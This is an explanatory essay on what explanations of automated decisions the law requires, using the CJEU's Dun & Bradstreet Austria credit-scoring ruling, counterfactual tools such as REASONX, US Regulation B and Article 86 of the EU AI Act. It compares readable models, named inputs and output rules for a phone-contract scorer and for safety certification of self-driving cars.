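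Yang does not accept a language model's written reasoning as a substitute, because it may not reflect the model's computation. Yang would leave everything between the checkpoints opaque, because large models represent far more concepts than they have dimensions, and giving each dimension a single meaning would sacrifice most of that capacity.

Small systems of this kind already exist, such as NLProlog, which Yang cites. It answers questions by building a logical proof whose steps are readable, while a network scores how similar two terms are within a step. Most such hybrids handle one narrow task with a small network. A version for large language models would need symbols for nearly every subject people ask about. Cyc, a project begun in the 1980s to write down general knowledge by hand, never achieved this, and Yang is trying to merge existing vocabularies instead. Researchers also have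 no general method for joining the symbols to the network or deciding what belongs in each. For example, exact rules suit the syntax of a programming language, but not deciding whether two words mean nearly the same thing.

Yang presents no experiments, and the two conditions don't ensure that a network's concepts are named correctly. The driving network that reported pedestrians as red lights would meet both.

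## A refused phone contract: what the law asks for and which place can supply it

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a contract that would have cost €10 a month. It relied on an automated credit check by another company, Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B), which had found her not creditworthy. The customer, known in the case as CK, wanted to know why. D&B sent her a score and said it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". According to the Vienna court that later handled the case, the information she received suggested that her credit standing was very good.

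The dispute led to the Court of Justice of the European Union's ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) on what people are entitled to learn about such decisions. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives them a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a decision is fully automated and has legal or similarly significant effects. In 2023, the same court held that a score from another company itself counts as the decision if the company receiving it "draws strongly" on it, as Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains. CK could therefore demand an explanation from D&B, although it was the phone company that had turned her down.

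### What CK could ask for

The Court held that people have a genuine right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise, intelligible and easy to obtain, and it must let people understand which of their data the system used. A company cannot avoid this duty by arguing that its system is complicated. The GDPR also lets people contest an automated decision, which is hard to do without knowing the reasons for it.

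The words "actually applied" make faithfulness a legal requirement. D&B's remark about equal weighting was short and clear, but it apparently did not describe the profile behind the refusal. The Court held that if the two results differed, D&B had to explain how it obtained the one the phone company used.

A formula has the opposite weakness, because it can be exact and still mean nothing to a customer. The Vienna court had appointed an expert, who thought D&B should disclose four things:

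- the personal data it had processed, such as date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula
- the value it had given CK for each factor
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value

So that CK could check all this, the expert also wanted D&B to list scores from the six months before and after hers. The Court of Justice held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is a concise and intelligible explanation.

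A US court had taken a different view of formulas in 2017, in a case that Beaudouin and colleagues describe. A school district in Houston used an algorithm to score its teachers. The court found that the teachers could not defend their rights without the equations and the source code, because they needed to replicate a score to check it for errors. The US court was concerned with checking a calculation, which takes the formula and the data, while the other court was concerned with deciding whether to contest a refusal, which takes a reason that an ordinary person can follow.

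The Court of Justice suggested that, for a credit profile like CK's, a national court could find it enough for the company to state how far different personal data would have changed the result. NYU's *Explaining Credit Scores* calls this suggestion "pragmatic-sounding", but the court in Vienna still has to decide what D&B owes CK.

D&B had also argued that a trade secret protected it from disclosing more. Austrian law generally denied people access to their data where access would reveal a trade secret, and the Court ruled that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket exclusion. A company that wants to keep something secret must show it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the customer may see. The same procedure applies to other people's personal data, such as the list of scores the expert wanted. A company can therefore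 use a readable scoring model without having to publish it.

### Three versions of a credit scorer

Suppose a company builds a hybrid scorer for phone contracts and wants to meet this duty.

In one version, the knowledge is at the inputs. A program turns two years of bills into a few named facts, such as how many the applicant paid more than 30 days late, and a neural network computes a score from them. The company can list the data it used, but it can't describe the principles by which the network combined them. But it can change one fact and run the network again. The result might show that the applicant would have got the contract with no late bills instead of three, which is an exact statement about the network even if its workings are opaque. This may be the cheapest design with a chance of satisfying a court. It only works if the inputs have names, because no customer could make sense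 of a change to one of the 32 numbers in NEURON's vectors. Each run also tests only one change, and the company chooses which changes to try.

In another version, the model itself is readable, for example a short table of points or a small decision tree. The company can then state the principles it applied. A tree with thousands of branches would fail for the same reason as a complex formula, unless somebody picked out the part that mattered. If the readable part is a network with labelled units, as in KBANN, the labels also have to be right, or the company will give a clear reason that isn't the one the system used.

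In the third version, a network decides, and a rule at the outputs refuses anyone who still owes the phone company money. When the rule causes the refusal, it fully explains it, and the customer knows what to do about it. But if the rule accounts for 300 of 1,000 refusals, the network made the other 700, and the record of the rule contains no reason for them. A language model could write a letter about each one, as in NEURON, and the letters would probably be easy to read. They could also be wrong about the network, just as D&B's remark about equal weighting was apparently wrong about CK's profile.

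### What would have to differ

*REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) presents a program that works out which changes would reverse a decision, under conditions that a person sets. The program works on decision trees, in which every path amounts to a list of inequalities, such as "age above 30.5" and "capital gain at most 5,119". It writes the person's data and conditions in the same form, combines them with the paths, discards impossible combinations and, if asked, finds the smallest change.

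Their simplest example has a tree with a single test, which could stand for a phone scorer. Suppose an applicant gets $x_1$ points for age and $x_2$ points for payment record, with one point for every six months of bills paid on time. The scorer refuses anyone with fewer than 5 points. This applicant has 2 points for each, so the total is 4. If $x_1'$ and $x_2'$ are the points that would have led to a contract, then

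$$x_1' + x_2' \ge 5$$

People can't choose their age, so the applicant adds the condition $x_1' = 2$. The answer is $x_2' \ge 3$, and the smallest change is $x_2' = 3$. The company can now write that the applicant would have got the contract with 18 months of bills paid on time instead of 12.

An applicant who suspects age discrimination would set a different condition. Holding the payment record fixed at $x_2' = 2$ gives $x_1' \ge 3$, so someone with more points for age and the same payment record would have got the contract. The first answer is useful for applying again, and the second for contesting the decision, which is the main purpose of the right in the GDPR. If the company alone sets the conditions, customers may only see the first kind of answer.

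State and colleagues ran the second kind of test on 1,000 people's income records. They held everything fixed except the recorded sex and checked whether the prediction could change. It never changed for a tree with up to three levels, but it changed in 12% of cases for a tree with up to five. They treat a change as a reason to investigate, not as proof of discrimination. The test also misses indirect effects, such as a model's use of working hours as a stand-in for sex.

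An answer can also go out of date. State and colleagues add a second tree that requires 6 points instead of 5, as might happen after retraining. The applicant now needs 4 points for payment record. Someone who read the company's letter and paid on time for another six months would have 3, and the company would refuse them again. REASONX can search for a change that satisfies both trees, but it can't account for a tree that hasn't been trained yet.

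In a more realistic example, State and colleagues use income records in place of credit applications and treat a predicted income of $50,000 or less as a refusal. One applicant is 19 and has no capital gains (profits from selling assets such as shares). With age held fixed, the smallest change that reverses the tree's decision is a capital gain of $5,119.01, which is of little use to most 19-year-olds. The applicant could add the condition that capital gains stay at zero, but that would exclude both routes the program had found. If the program found no answer, the company could still tell the applicant so, which would be more honest than suggesting a change the applicant can't make.

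### When the tree only imitates the scorer

If the scorer is an opaque model, a company can train a tree to imitate it and use REASONX on the tree. The answers are then only as reliable as the tree's match to the model. State and colleagues tested this on the income records and four credit datasets, using trees of up to three levels. Trees that imitated the whole model agreed with it in 77% to 98% of cases, depending on the dataset, while trees that imitated it only near one applicant agreed in 87% to 99%.

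The local trees also gave no answer for 35% of applicants in a set of German credit records. State and colleagues suggest that the made-up neighbours used to train a tree were sometimes so similar to the applicant that the model gave them all the same result. Their procedure varied only continuous features and held fixed 17 of the 20 features, which are ratings or categories. A company that must explain every refusal would need a better way to generate neighbours, or a different method for those cases.

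The company can easily remove some of the risk by running the suggested change through the real scorer before sending a letter, to see whether the decision changes. REASONX includes this check, running the model once for a single suggested case. For a range of values, it samples 10,000 cases by default and reports how many would succeed. A what-if statement that passes is true of the scorer, though a smaller change might also have worked. The check does not show that the tree's rule for the original refusal matches the scorer's reasons.

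The company could also let the tree make the decisions. On the income records, a tree with up to three levels was right 80.2% of the time, compared with 85.1% for XGBoost, 81.4% for a neural network and 80.4% for a random forest (a large collection of trees). Switching to the tree would lower accuracy by about five percentage points if the company now uses XGBoost, but by almost nothing if it uses a random forest.

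State and colleagues have not yet tested REASONX on users. It takes instructions in code and returns lists of inequalities, so somebody still has to turn its output into a letter a customer can understand.

### Principal reasons in the United States

According to Beaudouin and colleagues, Regulation B in the United States requires banks to give the "principal reasons" for refusing a loan, including whether they relied on a credit score. The duty applies whether or not an algorithm made the decision.

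Feature attributions suit this duty fairly well. In the invented loan example, a bank could give the debt and the missed payment, which had the highest SHAP scores, as its principal reasons. Readable inputs would be enough for that, even with an opaque network. But the scores did not show whether paying down the debt would have secured the loan, the kind of information the Court of Justice suggested giving.

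### Article 86 of the EU AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a second right to an explanation. In the wording reproduced in the *EU AI Act*, the right applies when an organisation bases a decision on output from certain high-risk AI systems, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and that person believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken".

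This right is broader than the one CK used, because the decision doesn't have to be fully automated. If an employee at the phone company had looked at the score and then refused the contract, Article 86 could still apply. The duty falls on the organisation that uses the AI system to make the decision, presumably the phone company in CK's case. It would have to explain how much the score counted and what else its staff considered. A record of the workflow and of any rules at the outputs would provide much of that explanation, but the phone company might need D&B's help to explain the score itself.

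Article 86 still seems to apply from 2 August 2026, the date set by the original timetable in *Article 113, EU AI Act*. An amendment came into force six days before that date. The National Law Review reports that it postponed the obligations for many high-risk systems, including those for credit assessment, to 2 December 2027. However, Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* specifies that the delay concerns sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX.

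Article 86 may not help customers much for now. It covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk have been postponed, so a company could argue that nobody can rely on the article before December 2027. As of late 2026, a customer refused by a fully automated check has a much stronger claim under the GDPR.

### Weighing the costs

Legal duties of this kind leave a company several ways to comply. Beaudouin and colleagues propose choosing between forms of explanation by first describing the context, then looking at what is technically possible, and finally comparing benefits with costs. They divide the context into four factors, which for the phone scorer might look like this:

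- **Audience:** a customer with no technical training, who will probably spend a few minutes on the letter
- **Impact:** a refusal that is a serious inconvenience but not a danger to life
- **Regulation:** the GDPR as interpreted in CK's case, and in time Article 86
- **Operation:** staff who have to answer complaints, but no safety certificate to obtain

They also list seven kinds of cost. The right-hand column applies these to the phone scorer.

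| Cost of explaining | Possible effect for the phone company |
|---|---|
| Design | Engineers have to define named inputs and build the what-if step |
| Lower accuracy | A small tree may misjudge more applicants than a larger model |
| Records | The company has to keep the applicant's data and the version of the model that decided, although privacy law favours early deletion |
| Trade secrets | A competitor who collects enough letters could work out the cut-offs |
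| Conflict with security and other policies | Fraudsters learn which details to fake |
| Less freedom later | A customer who reads that 18 months would have been enough will expect a contract after 18 months |
| Slower innovation | Every new version of the scorer needs tested explanations before release |

Many of these costs are hard to put into money, so Beaudouin and colleagues suggest rating each as low, medium or high and comparing it with the benefits, though two people could easily give different ratings. The company bears most of the costs while customers get much of the benefit, so a company that makes the comparison itself will tend to explain too little. Beaudouin and colleagues make a similar argument for regulation. Since the ruling in CK's case, a company in the EU can use the comparison to decide how to explain a fully automated refusal, but not whether to explain it.

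A small readable model is probably the best choice for the phone scorer if it is nearly as accurate as the alternatives. Design and record-keeping then take little work, because the tree is short and the company stores only a few facts about each applicant. If the model is much less accurate, the next best choice is a network with named inputs and what-if statements that the company has checked on the network itself. Rules at the outputs are a useful addition but aren't enough to meet the duty on their own.

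### An engineer and a safety certifier

An engineer at D&B who had to find out why CK's two results differed would need the formula, the intermediate values and the full list of steps, which the Court considered unsuitable for a customer. A what-if statement shows that a better payment record would have changed the decision, but not that two programs had weighted the same data differently. For this engineer, knowledge is therefore most useful where it makes the values passed between components readable, as the tissue map did for the Moorfields team when their system failed on a new scanner.

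Unlike a credit scorer, a car must be certified as safe. Beaudouin and colleagues imagine a partly self-driving car that does not slow down for a cyclist. The driver needs to know at once that the car has not recognised the cyclist, and any further detail would be distracting. An engineer investigating a crash needs a detailed record of every subsystem.

A certifier has to judge the car before it goes on sale, including how it will behave in situations nobody has tested. Certifiers usually compare software with a complete description of what it should do. Beaudouin and colleagues explain that this is difficult for neural networks because such a description is very hard to write, and because a network that keeps learning can change after approval.

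The outputs are the most promising place for this audience. A certifier can read a rule that limits the car's speed near any detected obstacle and see what it prevents, without understanding the network that steers. Limits built into the network, like those Kurd and Kelly designed for jet engines, serve a similar purpose. Another option is a "safety cage", which raises an alert when the input is too unlike the training data and switches to a procedure that doesn't use the network. None of these measures would satisfy CK, because they limit what the system can do but don't explain a particular decision. The speed limit alone isn't enough for the certifier either, who also needs evidence of how often the car fails to detect a cyclist.

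The costs also depend on the audience. A phone company can record each decision in a few lines of a database. Beaudouin and colleagues cite a proposal to fit autonomous systems with an equivalent of the aircraft flight recorder, which in a car could hold only the last three hours of driving data. That would normally be enough to investigate a crash, but not to trace a fault that developed over several weeks.
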